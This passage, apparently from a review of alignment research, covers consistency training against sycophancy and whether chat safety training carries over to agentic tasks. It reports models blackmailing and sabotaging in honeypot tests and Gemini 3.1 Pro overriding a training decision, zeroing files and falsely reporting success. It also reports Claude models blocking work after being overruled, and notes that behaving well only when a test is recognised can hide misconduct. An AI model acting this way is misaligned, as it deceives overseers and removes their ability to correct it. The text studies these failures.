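A model could learn to do this by noticing that B is wrong, or by ignoring whatever users suggest. Both rules give the same answer here, but they give different answers when the model would have chosen D and the user correctly suggests C.

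### Matching outputs and internal activity

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, match the model's outputs. The original model $\pi_0$ answers the plain question, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that answer to the question with the cue:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{cued}},\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}})$$

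This training doesn't require known correct answers, because the model generates its own targets. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. Each cue named a random option, so it was sometimes right, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue. If the cues had always been wrong, the model might have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. They also used 64 paraphrases of the cue and varied its position in the prompt.

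They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. The training reduced this excess from 23% to 3% on new sets of questions, while further training on the model's answers to questions without cues reduced it only to 16%. The training also helped with eight other influences, such as a misleading pattern in earlier examples or the question "Are you sure?" The average excess for these fell from 43% to 27%, a reduction of 37%. When the training used a single wording of the cue, the reduction was only about 20%, so paraphrasing the cue did help the training transfer here.

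Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared output matching with a new method that matches the model's internal activity. They first tried copying the activity from the plain prompt into a run on the cued one. With this done at every layer, Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Activation matching trains the model to produce similar activity by itself, with the loss

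$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cued}}) - h_{0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}}) \big\|^2\right]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activity at token $t$ and layer $l$ of the model in training, and $h_{0,t,l}$ is the original model's activity, which serves as a fixed target. The average covers only the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end, because training on every token was unstable. These tokens include the whole question and its options if the cue comes first, but there are almost none if the cue comes last.

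The table gives the share of questions on which each model resisted a wrong suggestion. For each method, Irpan and colleagues report the result from the best of several learning rates.

| Model | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
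| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. Activation matching barely changed its sycophancy and lowered its accuracy on plain questions by 2.5 points. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this because the user was always wrong.

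### Correct cues lose their influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested what happens when the user is right. They compared output and activation matching with two newer methods. One is attention matching, which Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. It trains each attention head to spread its attention over the question the same way with and without the cue.

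Rate matching comes from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued option equally often with and without the cue. In Gupta and colleagues' version, the reward for one sampled answer is

$$r = -(\hat{p} - p_{\text{ref}})(y - \hat{p})$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is the cued option and 0 otherwise, $\hat{p}$ is the rate of that option with the cue, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate without it. If a model says B 70% of the time with the cue and 20% without, another B earns −0.15 and any other answer earns 0.35. The reward is zero once the rates match. Because it depends only on the choice of option, it puts no direct pressure on how the model explains itself. Imran and colleagues wanted to avoid teaching models to hide a cue's influence.

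Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions with each method, using three random seeds. The cue always came before the question, and it named the correct option in 239 cases. They wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

To measure the influence of wrong cues, they counted how often a wrong cue switched the model to the suggested answer on questions it had answered correctly without a cue. For the kind of cue used in training, this rate fell from 49.0% to between 9.1% and 25.7% on Gemma, and from 55.5% to between 4.2% and 35.0% on Llama. Rate matching reduced it the most on both models.

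For correct cues, they took questions the model answered wrongly without the cue and counted how often the cue led it to the right answer. If training had taught the models to judge suggestions, this rate should have fallen much less than the rate for wrong cues. The table gives both drops in percentage points, averaged over six wordings and four positions in the prompt.

| Model and method | Drop for correct cues | Drop for wrong cues | Ratio |
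|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output matching | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, activation matching | 30.9 | 25.2 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 28.0 | 21.2 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 41.6 | 37.7 | 1.10 |
| Llama, output matching | 14.6 | 4.1 | 3.55 |
| Llama, activation matching | 24.7 | 18.6 | 1.33 |
| Llama, attention matching | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.36 |
| Llama, rate matching | 47.3 | 38.0 | 1.24 |

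Gupta and colleagues would have counted a ratio of 0.5 or less as selective, and every ratio here is above 1. The 3.55 ratio is an outlier because output matching hardly reduced how often Llama followed wrong cues, averaged over all positions. The other ratios somewhat exaggerate the loss for correct cues, which had more influence to begin with. When each drop is measured as a proportion of its starting rate, these ratios run from 0.84 to 1.06, so correct and wrong cues lost about the same share of their influence.

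The two measures use different questions, so Gupta and colleagues also compared both kinds of cue on the same questions. They chose questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, and suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Activation matching reduced how often Gemma followed the correct cue from 66% to 9%, and the wrong cue from 58% to 4%. Across both models and all four methods, the drop for the correct cue was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for the wrong cue.

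They planned neither of these comparisons in advance. But they had predicted that every method would make correct cues less effective in every training run, and this held for both models.

The same-question test also shows that the models could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones before training. They followed a correct suggestion 58–66% of the time and a wrong one 56–59% of the time. Consistency training therefore had little of this ability to remove. Its effect was that models that had usually gone along with the user on such questions now rarely did.

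### New positions and new kinds of cue

If the models had learned that a user's unsupported opinion is weak evidence, the opinion's position in the prompt shouldn't matter. The next table gives the share of wrong-cue following that each method removed at each of four positions. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
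|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output matching | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, activation matching | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, output matching | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, activation matching | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, attention matching | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, rate matching | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

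A model could thus almost always ignore "I think the answer is B" at the start of a prompt and follow the same sentence at the end. Cues near the end had more influence even before training, but the difference held among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often. For these, activation matching reduced cue-following by 82% when the cue came before the options and by 17% when it came after them. Unfamiliar wordings at the start of the prompt made little difference.

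These models process text from left to right, which probably explains part of the result. A cue at the start can change how the model represents the question and every option, and activation and attention matching train the model to undo those changes. A cue at the end comes too late to affect those representations, so the model has to resist it in some other way.

Llama with rate matching was much less sensitive to position. Gemma with rate matching also looks better than the others, but it had developed a strong preference for option D, which it chose on 54% of test questions without a cue. A model that always picks D will appear to resist every suggestion of A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this, rate matching reduced the following of wrong cues placed just after the options by only 18%, while output matching reduced it by 36%.

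Transfer to new kinds of cue was also weaker. The researchers tried five, including a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about one option and an argument for a wrong one. On average, Gemma's rate of following them fell from 54.6% to 42–49% with three of the methods and to 28.2% with rate matching. Llama's average rate fell from 42.1% to 18.8% with rate matching. Output matching left Llama's average unchanged, but the model followed a planted earlier answer less often than before and a wrong argument more often, 74% of the time instead of 51%.

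Gautam and colleagues reported that attention matching nearly eliminated the effect of cues on a held-out test, averaged over five models. Gupta and colleagues point out that this test used new questions with familiar cue wordings, so it differed much less from the training data.

### The same circuit still carries the errors

Training could make a model resist cues by removing the mechanism that made it follow them, or by reducing how much of a cue's influence reaches the answer. Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry this influence and are already present after pretraining. For the errors that cues still caused after training, they then replaced the activity of these heads with their activity on the plain prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected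 at most 12%.

The original models gave similar results, 82% for Gemma and 65% for Llama, so the old route was still in use after training. However, most of these errors came from kinds of cue that were absent from training, and training might have changed the route more for the familiar cue. Gemma still made enough errors on the familiar cue to check this, and the replacement corrected 88% to 97% of them.

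To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues also copied one block of layers' attention weights from the trained model into the original. After activation or attention matching, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to reduce what reaches the circuit, which could be why a cue in an unfamiliar place still reaches it.

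The four methods had similar effects on correct and wrong cues. Output matching may still work differently inside the model from methods that match internal activity, as Irpan and colleagues, and later Gautam and colleagues, concluded.

### Why ignoring the cue is the best solution

For output matching, a short derivation explains why correct cues lose their influence. The target answer comes from the original model's response to the plain question $x$, so it doesn't depend on the cue $c$. The expected loss on a question with a cue is therefore

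$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big] = H\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The first term, the entropy of the original model's answers, is fixed. The second measures how far the trained model's answers to the cued question are from the original model's answers to the same question without the cue, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So the loss is lowest when the cue has no effect, whether the cue is right or wrong. Ignoring the cue also minimises the losses for matching activity, attention and rates.

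In Gupta and colleagues' data, 80% of the cues were wrong, which gave the models little reason to trust them. But a higher share of correct cues wouldn't change the minimum of the training loss. Even if every cue were right, a model that got a plain question wrong would have to learn to repeat its mistake when the user suggested the right answer. Among the 239 questions with correct cues, the target differed from the cue 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama. As in the argument about a constant trait, if the response never changes with a feature, a model can only learn from the data that the feature is irrelevant.

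The obvious remedy is to make the targets depend on the cue. Gupta and colleagues tried this in two ways with output matching. The first sets a fixed probability that the user is right, such as 80%, and combines it with the model's own confidence using Bayes' rule. For example, if Gemma gives C a probability of 50%, B 20%, and A and D 15% each, and the user suggests B, the new target is B with a probability of 75%. If Gemma had been 97% sure of C, the target would still be C with a probability of about 87%. The second uses the correct answers. It keeps the model's right answers, corrects its wrong ones when the cue is right, and drops the remaining examples.

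Neither made the models selective. On Gemma, using the correct answers reduced the drop for correct cues from 38.4 points to 24.3, but it also reduced the drop for wrong cues from 30.4 to 22.9. The models mostly became more likely to follow both kinds of cue. This may be partly because the prompts contained so little information. A bare "I think the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so a model can distinguish the two cases only by its own knowledge of the question, which these small models often lacked.

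### What can be said for these methods

The sensitivity to position comes partly from the experiment's design. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue first so that activation matching could use the whole question, whereas Chua and colleagues varied the position. When Gupta and colleagues varied it too, output matching removed 93% of Gemma's wrong-cue following for cues at the end of the prompt, up from 18%. It removed 55% of Llama's, which it had previously increased. But Llama's improvement for cues at the start fell by about half, and the drop for correct cues was still larger than the drop for wrong ones, by a factor of 1.25 for Gemma and 1.42 for Llama. Varying the position taught the models to ignore cues in more places, including correct cues.

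The models were also small and had to answer with a single letter, while Chua and colleagues designed output matching for models that reason before they answer. A larger model that worked through the problem might respond to a correct suggestion by checking its work. But Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna in which training two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with an equivalent target made them agree less with users who suggested the correct answer.

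A more basic defence is that a developer may want the model to ignore unsupported hints. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and carries no information. The training cues were right about 20% of the time, so learning to disregard them was sensible for that data. An examiner who wants the model's own answer would also want it to ignore such hints.

Training for identical answers is less suitable where users know things the model doesn't. A pharmacist who says "I think it's B" about a drug interaction is probably right more than a quarter of the time, and a model should give that some weight even without an argument. None of these experiments varied how reliable the user seemed, so they don't show whether the trained models would have given the pharmacist's answer any weight.

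### When the model's plain answer is already sycophantic

Consistency training takes the model's behaviour on plain prompts as its standard. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examined what happens when that behaviour is already bad. They gave open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including output and activation matching.

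One experiment made models sycophantic by training them on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed an answer. The proposed answer was always correct in training, and the response always confirmed it. After training, the models also confirmed wrong answers. The training data paired varied prompts with a uniform response, and the models learned to agree unconditionally because no example showed them when to disagree.

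Activation matching then raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and reduced it in only two of 20 runs. Output matching raised it by 10.0 points, but the runs varied too much for this to be statistically significant. Africa and Mani say their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because their own models' answers to plain questions were often sycophantic to begin with, while Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered such questions without sycophancy. Examples of those sycophantic answers would strengthen the explanation, because it isn't obvious how a plain arithmetic question, with no proposed answer to agree with, would bring out sycophancy.

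The starting model also made a large difference. Across the two sizes of Llama tested, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base models but had almost no net effect in versions with ordinary post-training. The danger therefore seems greatest when developers apply consistency training early. The same methods often reduced other faults, such as reward hacking, so the results don't show that consistency training generally makes models worse.

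### Training on the model's own responses

A variant from May 2026 improves on output matching without changing its aim. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training answer the cued question itself. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain question, then scores every token of the answer. The difference at token $t$ is

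$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{cued}}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{plain}})$$

Training lowers this difference on average, which discourages tokens to which the frozen copy assigns a lower probability. If the cue leads the model towards B partway through its reasoning, training can correct it at that point. Ordinary output matching trains the model only on finished answers that never went wrong.

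The on-policy method cut the share of answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, averaged over three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Ordinary output matching cut it to 11.2%. The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. After sycophancy training, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three general tests with output matching, but no more than about 7 with the on-policy method. Han and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained models to resist disguised harmful requests.

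Still, the difference $\delta_t$ is zero for every possible answer only when the cue has no effect, so the ideal solution is the same as before. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy data, users always suggested a wrong answer, in both training and testing. Their method may well be a better way to teach a model to ignore cues, but these results don't show whether it preserves the influence of correct cues.

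### Responding to relevant differences

The relevance test has two requirements, and consistency training addresses only one. *Position* (Pres, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes invariance from equivariance. A model $f$ is invariant to a change $g$ in its input if the output stays the same, so that $f(g(x)) = f(x)$. It is equivariant if the output changes in a corresponding way $g'$, so that $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$. For example, a model that learns a new fact should also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact.

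Pres and colleagues class sycophancy as a failure of invariance, which is right when the user has added only a preference. But users often give a reason too. If a user says "I think it's B" about a sum the model can do for itself, the remark should have little effect on the answer. If the user adds "because you dropped a minus sign", the model should check the sign and change its answer if the user is right. Training only on bare suggestions doesn't teach a model how to respond to reasons. Output matching made Llama better at resisting bare suggestions but worse at resisting bad arguments.

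A model would need examples of both correct and incorrect suggestions. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Gupta et al., 2026) describes a method in which the suggested answer is correct half the time and reinforcement learning rewards the model for answering correctly either way. Models trained this way still did well when the suggestion was correct. The reward depends on whether the answer is true rather than whether it matches an earlier answer, so the developer has to know the truth, which consistency training was meant to make unnecessary.

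The coding agent with four failed tests could face both kinds of remark. If the person who assigned the work says "I'm sure everything passes now", the report should still list the failures. If they say the four tests cover a feature the team removed last week, and the project's history confirms it, the report should say that too. An agent that learned only to disregard users' suggestions would handle the first remark correctly but might leave the second out of its report.

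## Whether chat training carries over to tool use and other new tasks

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on conversations or short questions and then tested it on similar ones. For the coding agent, candour has to carry over to a more different task, from giving advice in a chat to reporting on its own work with tools. In the first half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested whether training carried over to similarly different tasks, and others did so on a smaller scale with the character-trained models from Maiya and colleagues. The results vary widely, partly because the new tasks differed from the training in different ways.

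### Declining temptations close to the test

Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment are honeypots, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one test, a model reads in a company's email that the company is about to wipe the model and that the person in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in such scenarios.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in the Claude 4 models to a gap in training. Nearly all the data used to train those models to be harmless consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly used in chat. The researchers think that in situations the training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. This gets some support from a test about sabotaging cancer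 research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour apparently depended partly on the name, as the context view would predict, though it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured its average rate of misconduct in three honeypots involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

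| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining them with reasoning about values, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Declining them with reasoning about values, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users, without the step that rewrites responses | 19% |

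The simplest dataset was built by generating scenarios like the honeypots, in which the assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI, and keeping about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined. Although every example showed the right action in a situation that differed from the test only in the details of the story, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

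Changing the responses had a much larger effect. The researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the responses, then removed it before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The assistant still declined, but it spent more of its response explaining why. In one transcript, an AI considers altering data that make it look worse than another system. It concludes that this would falsify records, decides to finish its urgent work, and plans to object to the unfair comparison through proper channels. In a transcript produced without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats discusses its goals at length and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two.

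Training on the responses with more ethical reasoning cut misconduct to about 3%. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because a partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results. The reasoning was part of the visible response, not a hidden chain of thought.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that misconduct fell further when the well-behaved responses in training followed a system prompt with instructions to be ruthless. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the responses don't show the bad trait requested in the prompt. The model therefore has to learn to behave well despite its instructions.

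### Advising users about their own dilemmas

In the ethical advice dataset, a user describes a difficult situation, usually one in which breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would serve a reasonable goal, and the assistant helps them think it through. The dataset contains no honeypots. In one example, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and that attackers have begun to exploit the delay. The architect asks what the limit should be. The assistant declines to pick a number, because people who know the grid should make that decision. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and whether approvals could be made faster without giving the software more authority.

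In training, the model only gives chat advice to a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the honeypot tests the model itself faces the dilemma, can act with tools and may lose something by behaving well. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be training on chats in which a programmer wonders whether to tell a manager about four failed tests.

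This is strong evidence that training in chat can change what a model does with tools, but weaker evidence that advice is inherently better training data, because the comparison changed the responses as well as the prompts. A fresh copy of Claude compared each advice response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit better. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such step for the near-test responses.

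Without rewritten responses, training on advice left misconduct at 19%, not far below the starting rate. Near-test data without rewriting brought it to 3%, but used about ten times as many tokens. If neither dataset had been rewritten, the near-test data would probably have looked better on this test. Skipping a similar step that improved the prompts raised misconduct only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. The responses all expressed one policy with or without rewriting, but the unrewritten ones may not have expressed it consistently or clearly enough for the model to learn it from 3 million tokens.

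The broader assessment matters because training on data close to a test can improve the score without improving much else. Kutasov and colleagues found that such data did not reduce misconduct on their held-out automated audits. Something similar may have happened in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on such data, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from that data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on it. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

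### Documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also tried training that contained no demonstrations in chat. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents written by other models about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They then added a small amount of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. These rates are for blackmail alone and for a lightly trained model, so they aren't comparable with the 22% in the table.

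Nearly everything about this test was new, since the documents were not conversations, gave the model no tools and did not focus on blackmail. Larger collections reduced the rate further, up to about 350 million tokens. Adding 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories could describe a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

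A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. The models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that they had partly absorbed it. But those models had often trained on more documents, which could have improved memory and behaviour separately. The models also answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" somewhat differently, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5, so they had learned about the character without entirely adopting it.

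The last of Anthropic's experiments comes closest to varying prompts while keeping the responses uniform. In the original reinforcement learning prompts, a user made a harmful request or tried to get around the model's safeguards, usually with no system prompt or a short one. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's message the same but added tool definitions and more varied, complicated system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request. In the earlier example of eight rules, such prompts would eliminate every rule that confines a trait to contexts without tools.

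Models trained partly on these prompts improved faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the training "substantially reduced" misconduct, but in their results they describe a "small but significant" increase in how quickly the model improved. The more modest description is safer to rely on. The experiment also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the benefit might have come from either. Offering the model a tool it doesn't need is also very different from having it work with tools for an hour and then report what went wrong.

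### Trained characters in work emails

In May 2026, other researchers put Maiya and colleagues' character-trained models in an agentic setting. Each model received a long system prompt that listed tools and described its situation, then a task from a user. It called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researchers ran the body of the email through the original persona classifier. They tested 10 of the 11 personas because they didn't have access to the misaligned one.

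The fully trained models had average F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94 on ordinary chat prompts, depending on the starting model, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. On the emails, models that had only the distillation stage scored 0.18 to 0.26, and models without character training scored about at chance, which is roughly 0.09 with 11 personas. So part of the character carried over to the emails, and the introspection stage helped more of it carry over. The size of the drop varied widely across personas.

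The test differs from the training in at least its tools, long system prompt and email format. The classifier may also be at fault, because it was trained to recognise personas from chat replies, and a sarcastic email may lack the clues that identify a sarcastic chat reply. If so, the score would fall even if the model stayed fully in character.

A follow-up distinguished between some of these possibilities. The researchers removed the agentic material from the system prompt and told the models to draft the email in an ordinary reply instead of sending it, so the classifier was scoring emails in both conditions. Most of the drop occurred only in the agentic version, and the email format accounted for a smaller part. A general inability of the classifier to score emails therefore can't explain most of the drop.

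It could still explain some of it, since emails that a model sends mid-task may be shorter or more formulaic than ones it drafts on request. Removing the agentic material also shortened the prompt, so its length may matter as well as the tools, much as Tülu 3's false denials weakened when other text came first. A better check would be to retrain the classifier on emails from models instructed to play each persona, or to have people read the emails.

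Even if the character did fade, it isn't clear that it should have stayed. A sarcastic assistant may write a plain business email because the user will be held responsible for it, which is a relevant difference from chat. A model that is honest with its user in chat has no comparable reason to be less honest when it uses tools. The email test also measures how a model sounds, not which tools it uses or what it decides, so it shows that a manner weakens in agentic work but not whether a value does.

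### Documents that changed answers more than behaviour

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less encouraging experiment with documents. The researchers tested whether training a model on documents about misbehaving AIs during midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, makes it misbehave, and whether documents about good AIs have the opposite effect. The documents came from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues and included news articles, film summaries and textbook chapters about an AI that faces a choice. The AI chooses well in one set and badly in the other.

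Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about good choices, around 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about bad choices, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same post-training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

The effect was weaker when the test was less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about the same fictional situations, the copies ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on documents about good choices scored highest. The order was the same on questions from an AI safety textbook, but the differences were smaller.

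OpenAI also ran seven chat tests with open-ended replies, on topics such as deception and advice on hard health or legal problems. The copy trained on documents about an AI making good choices scored about the same on five of them as the copy trained on documents about bad choices. It did better on a blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both copies scored at least as well as the one trained without such documents. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

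The agentic tests included programming problems that were unsolvable as stated, for example because they required an impossibly short program, so a model could pass them only by cheating. The coding agent that can't make four of its tests pass is in a similar position. The three copies did not differ significantly when averaged over all the agentic tests. The copy that had read about good choices behaved best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, and worst on a test of checking long documents.

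Training on text about well-behaved AIs therefore changed which option the model picked in multiple-choice questions about an AI in a story, but had no consistent effect on what the model did in realistic tasks. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice results would have expected a much larger effect on those tasks.

### What might explain the different results

| Training data | Model | Later training | What was new in the test |
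|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical advice (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4 | None reported in the experiment | The model's own dilemma, with tools |
| Documents and stories (Anthropic) | Base models of the Claude family | Chat data, and in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Conversation, tools and the dilemma |
| Chat in character | 4 to 8 billion parameters | None | Tools, a long system prompt and emails |
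| Documents about AIs' choices (OpenAI) | The size of o4-mini | Maths, coding and reasoning | Open-ended replies and actions |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this well, because the prompts were of the same kind and the assistant declined in both datasets. But explanations can't be sufficient, since OpenAI's documents also covered why the AI had rejected the alternative, and they had little effect on realistic tasks. A model may learn less from an explanation of a fictional AI's choice than from one the assistant gives in its own voice, or OpenAI's explanations may have been poor. Nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

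Model size could also matter, since a larger model may connect the advice it gives users to its own conduct more easily than a model with 4 billion parameters. But none of these studies varied size while keeping the data fixed, and Anthropic found that documents also helped a model in its smaller Haiku class. Size alone is therefore a weak explanation for the difference between the two companies' results with documents.

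Later training is a better candidate. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training used environments aimed at harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction. OpenAI's later training focused on solving problems. Scores on nearly all the chat tests rose in every copy during that training, which affected them more than the choice of documents did. A trait that survives training that reinforces it may still fade during training that doesn't. This is a concern for developers of coding agents, since much of an agent's training will reward working code.

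The type of data differed too. Anthropic's documents described one character in detail and from many angles, and later training taught the model to speak as that character. OpenAI's documents mostly described unrelated AIs in single situations, which may make a model less likely to treat their choices as its own. On the character view, this difference should matter. But Anthropic also got a clear reduction from 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs other than Claude, so the AI in the documents doesn't need to share the model's name.

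The two companies' results also conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's blackmail test was a slightly adapted version of Anthropic's scenario, and training on documents about good choices did help on that test. The results differ mainly on tests that Anthropic's document experiment did not include. Anthropic also did not train a copy of its model on documents about badly behaved AIs. OpenAI did, and that copy blackmailed no more than the copy trained without documents, so some of Anthropic's improvement might come from training on documents of any kind about AI ethics.

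### New scenarios for the trained models

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, and later tests give some idea of how the training extends to situations its designers did not have in mind. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models act as research agents in a fictional AI project. The project's team plans to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent has already objected and lost the argument, and the training run will begin that night.

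Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the approved files with zeros so that the run would appear to succeed without changing anything, then reported that all had gone well. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked detailed questions.

None of the five Claude models hid an intervention in a combined 100 runs. In 39 of those runs, they blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. The rates ranged from 2 in 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6. The models stayed candid in this setting but often didn't respect the team's authority, even though the training data had covered both. Models from other companies mostly behaved the same way, so Anthropic's methods may not be the reason. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce trouble, partly by trying them on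 Opus 4.5, so these rates don't estimate how often models intervene without permission in ordinary use.

### Good behaviour in what looks like a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a honeypot might decline the bait for that reason alone. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of its tests. If its rate of misconduct is $r$ when it doesn't suspect a test and $r_{\text{test}}$ when it does, the measured rate is

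$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1 - s)\,r + s\,r_{\text{test}}$$

A model might misbehave 22% of the time when it does not detect that it is being tested, and never when it does. Training that raised the share of tests it detected from zero to 86% would then lower its measured rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 3% without changing its behaviour outside tests.

This possibility is most troubling when a model is trained on near copies of a test, because that training could teach it to recognize honeypots. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to the company's own system card, Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. One of its responses to testers read, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Its near-zero blackmail rate is therefore hard to interpret.

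Test recognition is a less convincing explanation of the main result in *Teaching Claude Why*. Both near-test datasets used the same kind of prompt, so they should have made honeypots equally familiar, yet one left misconduct at 15% and the other cut it to 3%. The advice data contained no honeypots to learn from. Sonnet 4 also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have read about the scenario then. It could still have noticed that the story was contrived.

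The worry is greater for documents, since many describe AIs under observation. OpenAI acknowledges that its midtraining might have made models better at spotting tests rather than better behaved. That would fit the finding that documents about good choices and documents about bad choices both tended to raise scores in chat.

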